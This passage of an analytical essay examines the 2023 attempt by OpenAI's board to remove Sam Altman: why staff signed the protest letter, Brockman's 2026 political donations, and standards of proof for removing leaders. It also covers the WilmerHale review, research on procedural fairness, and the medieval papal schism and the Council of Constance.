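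Under oath, Murati stood by her criticisms but said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared "the company completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. She said she had been clear throughout that her task was to provide stability and get the team working again.

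Her account is coherent, because an executive can document a boss's faults hoping the board will restrain him, without wanting it to dismiss him. The 2022 document supports this reading, since people secretly planning to remove someone rarely begin by handing him a list of complaints.

Toner objects that Murati helped cause the collapse she feared. According to Toner, Murati said she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would have done much to legitimize it. Toner said Murati wanted to know how the wind would blow before she chose a side, but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team that her own reports had contributed to the dismissal. Toner lost her seat and has a reason to blame others, but her testimony is hard to dismiss,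 because employees who had heard on Friday that their interim leader shared the directors' concerns might have waited before choosing a side.

### Four explanations for the letter

The most charitable explanation is that the staff thought the dismissal was illegitimate because the directors had removed a successful leader without a hearing and on too little evidence. The letter's signers complained mainly about the process, and objected that the directors had given them no written evidence. Sutskever's deposition partly supports this view. He testified that he had not spoken to several people whose experiences he described in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him, and that he didn't recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. The employees may have been right to distrust the process, but they knew none of this at the time.

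A less flattering explanation is that the staff were protecting their wealth. Most startup employees cannot sell their shares whenever they like, so a sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was a rare chance to cash out. If they believed the company would fall apart without Altman, they had a strong financial reason to want him back. This explanation fits both the timing and the near unanimity, since almost everyone had something to lose.

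The wealth explanation has two weaknesses. First, carrying out the threat to join Microsoft would have damaged the company whose shares the signers owned, so the threat protected their wealth only if the board gave in or Microsoft compensated them. Second, one more name among 700 made little difference to the outcome, so an employee who cared only about money could have left the signing to others, much as a small shareholder leaves removing a chief executive to large ones. But signing had little downside, so even a weak motive could have been enough.

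Sutskever is the only central figure whom lawyers questioned closely about this in the published parts of the deposition. He said he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth, but at the trial he estimated his stake at about $7 billion. His denial may well be true, but it cannot settle the question because he has so much money in the company.

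The third explanation blames the directors' preparation. Sutskever had gathered material for months, but he called the final process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. The directors made Murati interim chief executive without first making sure she would defend their decision. They gave Microsoft almost no notice and had no fuller statement ready for the staff. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", testified that he never received "a specific answer" about why the directors had dismissed Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

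The directors had reasons for saying so little. A detailed accusation might have exposed their sources inside the company or led Altman to sue them, and in his texts to Murati he did wonder whether they were preparing to sue him. They also had to act in secret if Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped them, but that reason for secrecy ended with the vote. By Sunday they still hadn't given employees an example of Altman's alleged dishonesty, although they had a 52-page memo full of examples. Their silence was probably their worst mistake, because it gave Altman's supporters the weekend to supply their own explanation. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony is secondhand, so it is only modest evidence that the calls took place.

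The fourth explanation is that many people signed because their colleagues had. Employees posted hearts in support of Altman and repeated the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Briefly's *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing* quotes a later interview in which Brockman described employees canceling Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards to hear speeches about what to do next. In such a setting, a missing signature is easy to notice. Refusing would also have been awkward for anyone who might soon be working for Altman again or asking him for a job at Microsoft.

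A commenter in the forum discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* compared the letter to the Anticharter, a document that people in communist Czechoslovakia signed publicly because they feared losing their jobs. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign could have found another well-paid job within weeks. But it shows why a count of public signatures may overstate private support.

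The text messages also make it harder to see the letter as the staff's independent view. During the Sunday night exchange, Altman asked Murati, whose name was first on the letter, whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Altman was thus discussing when to use a letter about his own job, though that doesn't make the other signatures insincere.

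### Evidence that could separate the explanations

All four explanations could be partly true, and each is consistent with the total number of signatures. They differ on who would have signed most readily and what would have changed the signers' minds.

| Explanation | Who should have signed most readily | What would have changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The dismissal was illegitimate | People who cared most about fair process, whatever shares they owned | Only stronger evidence than the board had |
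| Staff protected their wealth | People with the most shares to sell | A guarantee that the sale would go ahead without Altman |
| The board prepared and explained badly | People who had heard least about Altman's conduct | The evidence that the board already had |
| Signatures spread through social pressure | People whose close colleagues had already signed | A secret ballot |

The most useful record would be a list of signatures with the exact time of each and the signer's team, starting date and shares. If employees who had joined too recently to sell any shares signed as quickly as everyone else, the wealth explanation would look weaker. If whole teams signed within minutes of their managers, social pressure would look like a more likely explanation, although teammates also share information and might have reached the same opinion without pressure. The roughly 20 to 70 people who did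 not sign would also be worth interviewing, since some may have objected and others may have been on vacation.

It is harder to tell an illegitimate dismissal from a badly explained one. Researchers could show former employees the memo and ask whether they would have signed after reading it, but those employees now know how things turned out. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, almost ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Someone who became rich after Altman's return may find it hard to imagine how they would have judged the evidence in 2023.

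Poor preparation is the best-supported explanation so far for why the board lost control so quickly. The evidence for it is sworn testimony from people on both sides and the directors' own public statement. Money and social pressure probably help explain why support for Altman became almost unanimous, but there is much less direct evidence about either. It is uncertain whether a well-prepared board could have kept enough of the staff, because the directors gave in before anyone could learn how many of the signers would have carried out their threat to leave.

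### Whose consent the staff could give

Every employee had the right to quit, and a board that cannot persuade people to work for it has a serious problem even if its decision is correct. But the right to quit does not include the right to decide who runs the organization. By leaving together unless the directors resigned, the employees would have been using their right to quit to get something close to that power.

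That might be acceptable if OpenAI existed for its staff, as a workers' cooperative does, but its stated purpose is to benefit humanity. The 770 employees were a tiny part of humanity, and they were better paid and had more to gain from OpenAI's growth than almost anyone else. They were willing to work for Altman, but that does not show that the public, which would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, was willing to have him in charge.

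The staff's opinion could still be good evidence about what served the public, because they saw Altman at work and knew far more about the technology than outsiders did, but its strength depends on what they knew about the dispute. Sutskever and Murati, two of the people who knew the complaints in most detail, had raised serious concerns about him. Most of the signers had presumably not seen the memo, and they objected to the board's replacing Murati without knowing that she had supplied much of its evidence. Their opinion therefore counts for less, as a patient's consent does when the surgeon has withheld test results, whoever was to blame for the staff's not being told.

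The signers may also have given little thought to the harm Altman's return could do. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk's side that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. She said OpenAI later dissolved her safety team. These changes may have had causes other than the dismissal, but they affect the public more directly than they affect someone deciding whether to sell shares.

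A board still has to consider its staff, because if a lawful removal leaves an organization unable to function, its beneficiaries may be worse off than they were under the old leader. Directors therefore need enough support to keep the work going, which might mean a respected interim leader and a few dozen essential engineers rather than the approval of 90% of employees. OpenAI's directors seem to have assumed they would get this support, and they did not secure it before they acted.

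### The campaign against Brockman's donations in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI employees put pressure on one of their leaders instead of defending him. The dispute concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts). It supported candidates friendly to the AI industry and campaigned against those who wanted stricter regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had announced that Brockman, still OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million in two equal parts. They paid the first in 2025.

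Brockman said he was giving in a personal capacity. Some employees didn't accept the distinction and criticized the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on AI policy and politics for the staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). OpenAI then stated publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

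In July a group of employees announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. The sum was less than 1% of Brockman's first gift, so its value was mainly symbolic, but donating let employees oppose him in public without resigning or attacking OpenAI itself. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI workers' political donations aligned them with Anthropic, a direct competitor.

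Lovely's headline credits the employees with forcing Brockman to back down, but the order of events supports a more cautious account. The second payment was due in the first three months of the year and had not arrived by the end of June, so Brockman may have had doubts before the argument at work became serious. In May he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The July donations came too late to explain a message he sent in June.

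Public hostility is another possible cause. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes a group so unpopular that about a hundred Democratic campaign workers wrote to their party's leaders urging them to refuse its money. That letter also came after Brockman's message, though the wider backlash had begun earlier. The best evidence that employees influenced Brockman is the message itself, in which he gave the distraction "for people here" as a reason for his regret. He was writing to them and had an interest in calming them, but their criticism very likely made some difference.

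The employees made limited gains. OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future, Brockman expressed regret, and a promised $25 million did not arrive. But Brockman kept his job, and he did not ask for his first gift back or promise never to give again. The group also had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could easily continue without him.

The episode is some evidence that OpenAI's staff don't act only to protect their wealth. Some of them spent their own money to oppose a group campaigning for lighter regulation, which might well have raised the value of their shares. But they were a small part of the workforce, and the money was a small sacrifice for people with valuable shares. In 2023 nearly everyone signed the letter, and the outcome could have affected most of what they owned.

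The demands of the two campaigns also differed greatly. Brockman could satisfy his critics by not writing a check, which required little of him. Employees who wanted to remove a chief executive would be asking him to give up the post that let him reward or dismiss them. In 2023 the staff had Altman's help, an offer from Microsoft and a board that was already divided. Employees trying to force out a leader whom the board and investors supported would probably have none of these advantages.

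## What has to be proved against a leader, and to whom

The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023 complained that the directors had given them no written evidence against Sam Altman. The directors had no legal duty to provide any, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive at will doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. Whether such a board should have to prove its case depends on how much time that would take, how much confidential information it would reveal, and how much more willing it would make people to accept the result.

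### At will, for cause and by trial

If people can remove a leader at will, they need only enough votes. To remove a leader for cause, they also need a recognized ground, and the leader can sue if they act without one. In a removal by trial, an accuser must prove the charge to a tribunal before the leader loses the post.

| | At will | For cause | By trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs persuading | The voters | The voters, and a court if the leader sues | The tribunal |
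| Leader's chance to answer | None required | Usually before the vote | Before and during the hearing |
| Typical time | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Months or years |
| Secrecy | Reasons can stay private | The leader and the voters see the charges | Most evidence becomes public |

Removal at will lets a board act first and investigate later. In November 2019 the directors of McDonald's dismissed their chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee. They treated the dismissal as without cause, which avoided a fight over proof but let him keep valuable severance benefits. The next summer a tip led the company to evidence of three more relationships, and it sued him. He returned more than $105 million in a 2021 settlement. By then he had been out of power for two years. A board that had to prove misconduct before removing him might still have been disputing the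 evidence with him.

In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a fight over the company that owned the MGM film studio, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that shareholders could remove two directors for cause before their terms ended. The directors first had to receive specific charges, adequate notice and a full chance to reply. Because most shareholders vote by proxy, the reply had to reach them before or with the request for their votes. The court accepted a deliberate campaign of harassment against management as cause, but not an attempt to win control of the company. These requirements make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but the leader may use the notice period to rally supporters.

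A trial produces the best evidence and takes the longest, as the National Rifle Association case showed. The jury applied the ordinary civil standard, which requires that a claim be more likely true than not. Some serious civil claims, including fraud in many states, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal charges require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

A board has no fixed standard of proof, but it can work one out from the harm its mistakes would do. Suppose removing a good leader would do harm A, keeping a bad one would do harm B, and the accusation is true with probability p. The expected harm is (1 − p) × A from removing the leader and p × B from keeping them, so removal is better when p is greater than A / (A + B). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. If keeping a bad leader is nine times as bad as removing a good one,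 the threshold is 10%.

Nine out of ten leaders removed on evidence that only just meets this threshold would be innocent. Good candidates would then avoid the job and staff would stop trusting the board, which would increase A and raise the threshold. A suspension does less harm than dismissal if the accusation is false, so weaker evidence can justify it.

### Two trials at Constance

The Council of Constance tried two popes, and its proceedings show how much a formal trial can add to the removal of a leader, though popes are only an analogy for chief executives.

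John XXIII had fled the city in March 1415. According to *Deposition of John XXIII*, the council summoned him on May 2 to answer charges that included heresy, selling church offices, wasting church property and living scandalously. He secretly asked three cardinals to represent him, but they refused, and the council ruled that he had to appear in person. On May 14 it summoned him a third time, found him in contempt for staying away and suspended him.

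The council had ordered an inquiry only the day before. Extracts in *The Council* (2020) from the journal of Guillaume Fillastre, one of the three cardinals, show that officials had examined ten witnesses by then. The session heard only a summary of their testimony. On paper, church law gave bishops far more protection. Gratian's *Decretum* included a rule, forged in the dispute over Pope Symmachus, that required 72 witnesses to condemn a bishop.

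Commissioners then drew up seventy charges and cut them to fifty-four before presenting them, although the decrees in *Council of Constance (1414-1418)* give the number as forty-four. The charges against John included poisoning his predecessor, incest and offering to sell the head of John the Baptist to the Florentines. On May 25 the council heard the charges, along with the number and kind of witnesses for each. The next day five commissioners took the charges to John, who was under guard eight miles away, and invited him to answer in person. He refused to read them and submitted to the council, asking only that it spare his honor.

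The council deposed John on May 29, 27 days after the first summons. It found that he had fled unlawfully, sold offices, wasted church property and caused scandal, and that he had persisted after repeated warnings. It did not find him guilty of heresy, although the summons had alleged it. Its grounds were close to Huguccio's exception for a pope who ignores warnings about notorious crimes. The council also declared that it was curing any defects in its procedure, so the same body had accused John, judged him and excused any mistakes it had made.

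Historians have doubted many of the charges. *Deposition of John XXIII* draws only one firm conclusion from the list, that John could inspire deep hatred. It argues that he fell because he stood in the way of reuniting the church, and that the council held him to a moral standard that many earlier popes would have failed. Savage's *John XXIII, Antipope* adds that scholars now largely reject the poisoning story and that some now judge him less harshly overall. Martin V, the next undisputed pope, made him a cardinal again in 1419. That may have been a political gesture, but it would have been a strange one if Martin believed John was a poisoner.

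The council was more patient with Benedict XIII. It opened proceedings in November 1416, twice found him in contempt for not appearing, set up an inquiry and passed sentence on July 26, 1417. During those months it admitted envoys from Navarre and Castile, two kingdoms that had recognized him. Castile's envoys joined five weeks before the sentence, so some of his most important former supporters belonged to the body that judged him.

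In its sentence against Benedict, the council called him a heretic who had already lost every right to the papacy "by the law itself". Because he still claimed to be pope, it also deposed him "as a precautionary measure". The council thus relied on both automatic loss of office, which Bellarmine later defended, and an act of removal. A modern board could do the same by declaring that a leader's contract has ended and also dismissing the leader in case it hasn't.

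Both men had notice and a chance to answer, which Altman did not, but neither had an impartial judge. Provvidente argues that the council used its heresy cases, such as that of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, to establish itself for a time as the highest court in the church. His argument does not cover the trials of the popes, but the council had a similar interest in those. If it had acquitted John, it would have had to explain why it was still meeting without him.

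Acceptance also depended on more than the formal process. John gave in after a hurried trial because he was a prisoner with few friends, while Benedict never accepted the verdict of a much longer one.

### The case against Altman

OpenAI's directors held no hearing before they dismissed Altman, and the public learned most of their reasons from sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026. Helen Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Tasha McCauley blamed his conduct for repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as The Mendocino Voice reported.

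Ilya Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On the first page of his memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives, and of setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

A pattern of contradictory statements can be good evidence, because twenty are unlikely to all be misunderstandings, but only if they come from independent sources. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever traced much of his memo to Mira Murati. He had written, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. If three people in such a chain are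 each right 90% of the time, the final claim is right only about 73% of the time.

Other parts of the case were firsthand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati testified, according to Khaleej Times, that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her. These accounts from close colleagues are decent evidence that he was not always candid, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive, since an executive who dislikes conflict may tell each person what they want to hear.

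Altman denied being dishonest, telling the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to Wang, he also said that he had not been trying to deceive the board, that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't known about some of the accusations. The last claim is plausible, because the directors never presented him with the memo. No court has ruled on who was right.

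Under the at-will standard, the directors did not need a ruling to remove him. It was enough that they no longer trusted him. A board can't do its job if it doubts what its chief executive tells it, even if the doubts later turn out to be unfounded. But only the directors could confirm that they had lost trust in him, which is why this reason persuaded so few of the staff.

### The WilmerHale review

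The board that took over in November 2023 formed a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review of the events around Altman's dismissal and his and Brockman's removal from the board. The committee interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before finishing in March 2024, after about three months.

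According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. WilmerHale also found that the directors had believed removing Altman would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

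WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Both findings can be true, because very little conduct forces a board to dismiss someone. They leave open whether a reasonable board would have dismissed Altman even though it didn't have to. The lawyers also found that the directors' public statement had "accurately recounted" their reasons. This confirms that the directors thought Altman had not been candid, but it doesn't settle whether they were right.

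Sutskever's memo listed a complaint about the safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo as an example of lying. He accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, had said about the review, and he did not know whether the model had gone through it. The directors could therefore have cared about the alleged lie without thinking the model was dangerous, which would be consistent with the finding about safety.

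Outsiders cannot check any of this against the evidence because OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith. That conclusion did not help the new board, which makes the review somewhat more credible. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have called that deal into question. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

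### Whether fair process wins acceptance

Psychologists have long studied whether people accept decisions they dislike when they think the process was fair. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. How fairly they felt officials had treated them affected their view of the officials' legitimacy more than whether they got the result they wanted. But people who already respected the police may have been more likely to think they were treated fairly.

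Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this more directly in an experiment that gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. Those who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, but those who commented too late still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. A hearing can therefore make a process seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision.

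Colquitt and colleagues (2001) combined 183 studies of fairness at work. After correcting for measurement error, they found that employees' belief that procedures were fair correlated at 0.57 with their commitment to the organization and at 0.48 with their satisfaction with the outcome, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These are strong relationships, but employees often rated fairness and their own attitudes in the same survey, and generally contented people tend to give high scores to everything.

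Studies of bad news at work are more relevant to a dismissal. Greenberg (1990) followed factories where a company temporarily cut pay by 15%. Employee theft rose, but less where managers explained the cut fully and sympathetically. Lind and colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. About 1% of those who felt most fairly treated brought wrongful-termination claims, compared with 17% of those who felt least fairly treated. A hearing might therefore make a dismissed leader less likely to sue.

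Results are less consistent when researchers make a procedure fairer and measure the effect. In Queensland, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) had police follow a script designed to be respectful and informative at a randomly chosen half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations. Among drivers who returned a survey, those who heard the script had a better opinion of the police. MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, and drivers ended up less satisfied. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the field and concluded that nobody had yet shown that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law. In experiments on political decisions, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that fair procedures helped, but that whether people got the outcome they wanted mattered far more.

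None of these studies examines anything very close to a workplace revolt. They mostly measure how individuals react to a decision about themselves, while OpenAI's employees were reacting together to a decision about someone else. Few participants had much money at stake, and none had a rival employer offering jobs to all their colleagues. The research gives a board good reason to explain its decision and hear the leader. If OpenAI's board had done so, some staff would probably have hesitated to revolt, but the studies give little reason to think that even a perfect hearing would have persuaded 700 people to accept a decision they expected to destroy their company.

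### A leader accused of neglecting safety

Suppose employees accuse an AI developer's chief executive of hiding a test in which a new model helped plan a cyberattack. The test records would help attackers, so the board can't publish them. Experts disagree about whether the test measured a real danger. The chief executive says the result was a fluke and that everyone who needed to know about it did.

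The board's case is much easier to prove if it asks whether the chief executive followed the rules and told the truth, rather than whether the model was safe. David Schizer, testifying for Musk, said that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. In such a case, directors would need to establish what the rules required and what the chief executive did and told people. They can often do this from emails and meeting records, and a judge or an employee can understand the findings without being able to assess the model.

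The board may also be able to wait for stronger evidence if it can halt a release, because keeping the chief executive for another month does less harm while the model is on hold. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker notes. It is less clear whether Anthropic's board has this power. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly left such decisions to the board.

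There are three main ways to show others that the evidence is sound:

- **An independent investigator** can read confidential records, question witnesses and hire technical experts. WilmerHale took three months, which is too long if a dangerous model is already in use, and the public has to trust whoever chose the investigator.
- **A sealed report to a regulator** can reach an outsider on the day of the dismissal without revealing secrets. It also fixes the board's reasons on that date, so directors can't improve them later. But staff can't read it, and an official who says nothing about it gives them no reason to change their minds.
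- **A published statement** reaches the staff directly and lets the leader respond. It can also expose informants, help attackers or lead to a defamation suit.

A board could combine them. It might suspend the chief executive, send the records to a regulator the same day, and publish one or two well-documented examples that are safe to reveal. An investigator whom both the board and the chief executive's supporters trust could then have 30 days to report, and the chief executive could answer in writing before a final vote. If the investigator found nothing, the chief executive could return. The suspension would still do damage, but less than a dismissal that the board had to reverse after five days.

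American securities rules already require a listed company that removes a director for cause to publicly describe the disagreement behind the removal and let the director file a reply. A company that dismisses its chief executive must announce the departure but doesn't have to explain it. These rules now cover Anthropic and would cover OpenAI after a share offering. An ownerless organization could use its bylaws to require the same explanation and right of reply when it removes its chief executive.

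The narrower question does not help with a chief executive who follows every rule, hides nothing and still takes risks that most of the directors think are reckless. An investigator would have no lie to document and could report only that experts disagree. The directors would have to rely on their own judgment, which is the best argument for letting them dismiss a chief executive without cause.

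## How the medieval church came to have three popes and returned to one

When a board removes a leader on its own judgment, some people may accept the decision while others keep obeying the old leader. The Latin church had this problem for almost forty years. From 1378 it had two popes, each with his own cardinals, law courts and tax collectors, and from 1409 it had three. Churchmen tried to remove a pope in 1378, at the Council of Pisa in 1409 and at the Council of Constance between 1414 and 1418. Only Constance left the church with a single pope whom nearly everyone obeyed. A generation later the Council of Basel relied on much the same doctrine to try to remove another pope, and failed.

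### The cardinals who elected two popes

Popes had lived in Avignon, in what is now southern France, for most of the fourteenth century, and most of the cardinals were French. Gregory XI brought the court back to Rome in January 1377 and died there in March 1378. The Romans feared that a French successor would move the court away again. While sixteen cardinals met in the Vatican to choose the next pope, a crowd outside shouted through the night for a Roman, or at least an Italian. An archive on papal elections at California State University, Northridge (CSUN) cites an inquisitor in Rome who reported that the city's leaders had put up a wooden gallows in St. Peter's Square. On April 8 the cardinals chose Bartolomeo Prignano, the Italian archbishop of Bari, who took the name Urban VI.

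For several weeks the cardinals treated Urban as pope. They enthroned him, asked him for favors, crowned him on April 18 and wrote to the emperor and other Catholic rulers to announce his election. According to New Advent, one of the cardinals, Robert of Geneva, wrote to the king of France and the count of Flanders in support of Urban. But Urban insulted the cardinals and insisted on staying in Rome, and they began to leave the city. In a manifesto of August 5, translated in *The Great Schism* in Fordham's Medieval Sourcebook, they declared that the Romans had threatened to kill them and had given them no time to deliberate. They wrote that they had picked Urban because they thought his conscience would make him refuse. On September 20 they elected Robert of Geneva, two days after Urban had appointed new cardinals. Robert became Clement VII and later settled in Avignon.

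The cardinals argued that fear had made the April election void, so Urban had never been pope and the office was empty. They did not claim to be deposing a pope, which the maxim that nobody judges the first see would have forbidden.

This argument depended on what the cardinals had been thinking on April 8, and they were the main witnesses. Anyone who believed their letters from April had to recognize Urban, while believing the manifesto meant accepting that they had misled half the rulers of Europe in the spring, which was a reason to doubt them in August too. Nearly the same men had elected both popes, so rulers could not decide by comparing Clement's electors with Urban's, as they could have if a small faction had elected Clement.

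Baldus of Perugia, a lawyer who wrote for Urban's side, refused to consider any evidence about the conclave itself. He argued that only the cardinals could know what had happened there and that they could not testify for or against themselves. According to CSUN, this goes too far, since the archbishop guarding the conclave could see into it and spoke with the cardinals.

But the surviving testimony often conflicts. In documents printed in CSUN's *Sede Vacante 1378*, the papal chamberlain, Pierre de Cros, testified that he had secretly sent a courier, Pierre de Murles, to warn the king of France not to believe the official news. One of Urban's new cardinals testified that he had asked de Murles, on his conscience, whether Urban was really pope, and that de Murles had said yes and that the cardinals thought so too. Another witness reported that Cardinal Pedro de Luna had rewritten his letters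 to the Spanish kings overnight, before Urban could read them. Most of these witnesses had taken sides by the time they testified, and some were repeating what others had told them.

Historians still disagree about the election. The Catholic Church counts Urban's line as the true one. The historian Gayet, whom CSUN quotes, complained that this view owed much to Raynaldi, an earlier church historian. Gayet said Raynaldi had seen the evidence on both sides and published only what favored Urban. The cardinals probably did fear for their lives on April 8. The best evidence for Urban is that they kept treating him as pope after the crowd had gone home, though they were still in a city his supporters controlled.

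### How the kingdoms divided

No court had authority over both popes, so each ruler had to choose. According to Christianity Today, France, Castile and Scotland backed Clement, while England and much of the German Empire backed Urban, in line with their existing alliances. England and France were at war, and Scotland was France's ally. Aragon later joined the Avignon side. Neither pope had enough power to drive out the other.

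Castile made an unusual effort to choose between the two popes based on evidence. In 1380 its ambassadors took statements from witnesses in Avignon and Rome, using prepared questions. An assembly of Castilian clergy then heard representatives of both popes over the winter, and in May 1381 the kingdom declared for Clement. But Castile was also an ally of France, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence affected its decision.

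The split outlasted the two popes because each had appointed cardinals who could elect a successor. The Roman cardinals elected three more popes, the last of them Gregory XII in 1406. When Clement died in 1394, the Avignon cardinals elected Pedro de Luna, who became Benedict XIII. By then many bishops owed their posts to one line or the other and could expect to lose them if their side gave in.

### The French withdrawal of obedience

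France tried to end the schism by pressuring its own pope, Benedict. Before his election, he and the other cardinals had sworn to work for reunion by every possible means, including resignation. He told envoys from the University of Paris that he could lay down his office as easily as his cap. In February 1395 a synod in Paris recommended that both popes resign, but Benedict refused.

By August 1396 the university had hardened its official position and was demanding that France stop obeying Benedict altogether, according to *DE SUBTRACTIONE OBEDIENTIE II* (2009), a chapter on the universities' part in the dispute. Some in Paris disagreed, including Pierre d'Ailly, who preferred a council of Benedict's own followers. The University of Toulouse opposed the Parisians.

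France withdrew its obedience in July 1398. Most of Benedict's cardinals left him, and soldiers besieged him in his palace at Avignon. He held out for more than four years, escaped in March 1403 and regained France's obedience that May without having resigned.

The withdrawal failed partly because Benedict had other supporters. Aragon stayed with him, and opposition in France, centered on Toulouse, was strong enough that the king had to tell his officials to enforce the policy. The Roman side had no reason to make a matching sacrifice. Oxford had already rejected the Parisian plan for resignation, and the Roman pope could only gain from his rival's troubles.

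France also had nobody to replace Benedict. Its clergy would not accept the Roman pope, so they had no pope at all, and many found that the crown and the bishops taxed them at least as heavily as Benedict had. OpenAI's staff were in a stronger position when they threatened to leave in 2023, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The comparison is loose, and historians of the schism do not make it, but in both cases the force of a refusal to obey depended on the alternatives open to those refusing.

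### Pisa elects a third pope

The next attempt came from the cardinals of both sides. At his election in 1406, Gregory XII had sworn to resign if the Avignon side agreed to a joint election. He had also sworn not to appoint new cardinals during reunion talks, except to match the number on the other side. For more than a year afterward, he and Benedict failed to meet.

In May 1408 Gregory appointed four new cardinals without consulting the old ones, who refused to attend the ceremony. According to CSUN's *Sede Vacante 1409*, one cardinal then slipped out of Lucca, where Gregory was staying, and Gregory's nephew chased him with troops. Seven more left that evening, and the group gathered at Pisa. Three of the four cardinals Benedict had sent to Italy to negotiate joined them.

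The two groups called a council and agreed to elect a new pope together. This partly solved the problem left over from 1378, because most of the true pope's cardinals would take part in the election whichever line was true. But the cardinals could elect someone only if the office was vacant, so on June 5, 1409, the council deposed both popes as notorious schismatics, heretics and perjurers. It declared that they had already lost the office through their own acts and then also deprived them of it by sentence, as the Council of Constance later did with Benedict.

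Just 21 days after the sentence, 24 cardinals elected Alexander V. He died the following year, and Baldassare Cossa succeeded him as John XXIII.

Most of Europe accepted the new line of popes, but Gregory and Benedict each held a rival council and kept enough supporters to carry on. Some supporters had a personal reason not to change sides. Carlo Malatesta, a nobleman who sheltered Gregory, governed part of Italy as Gregory's legate, so his own authority was in doubt if Gregory was not pope.

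| Line | Claimant after 1410 | Main supporters | How his claim ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Gregory XII | Naples until 1412, Malatesta, some German princes | He resigned in 1415 |
| Avignon | Benedict XIII | Aragon, Castile, Navarre, Scotland | Most supporters left, and the council deposed him in 1417 |
| Pisa | John XXIII | France, England, much of Italy and Germany | The council deposed him in 1415 |

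The cardinals at Pisa had good arguments and more support than either pope, but they made the mistake of electing a successor before they had won over the people who still obeyed Gregory and Benedict. Their work still helped later, because it brought most of the cardinals together and the Council of Constance began as a council of the Pisan line.

### Three claims and three endings at Constance

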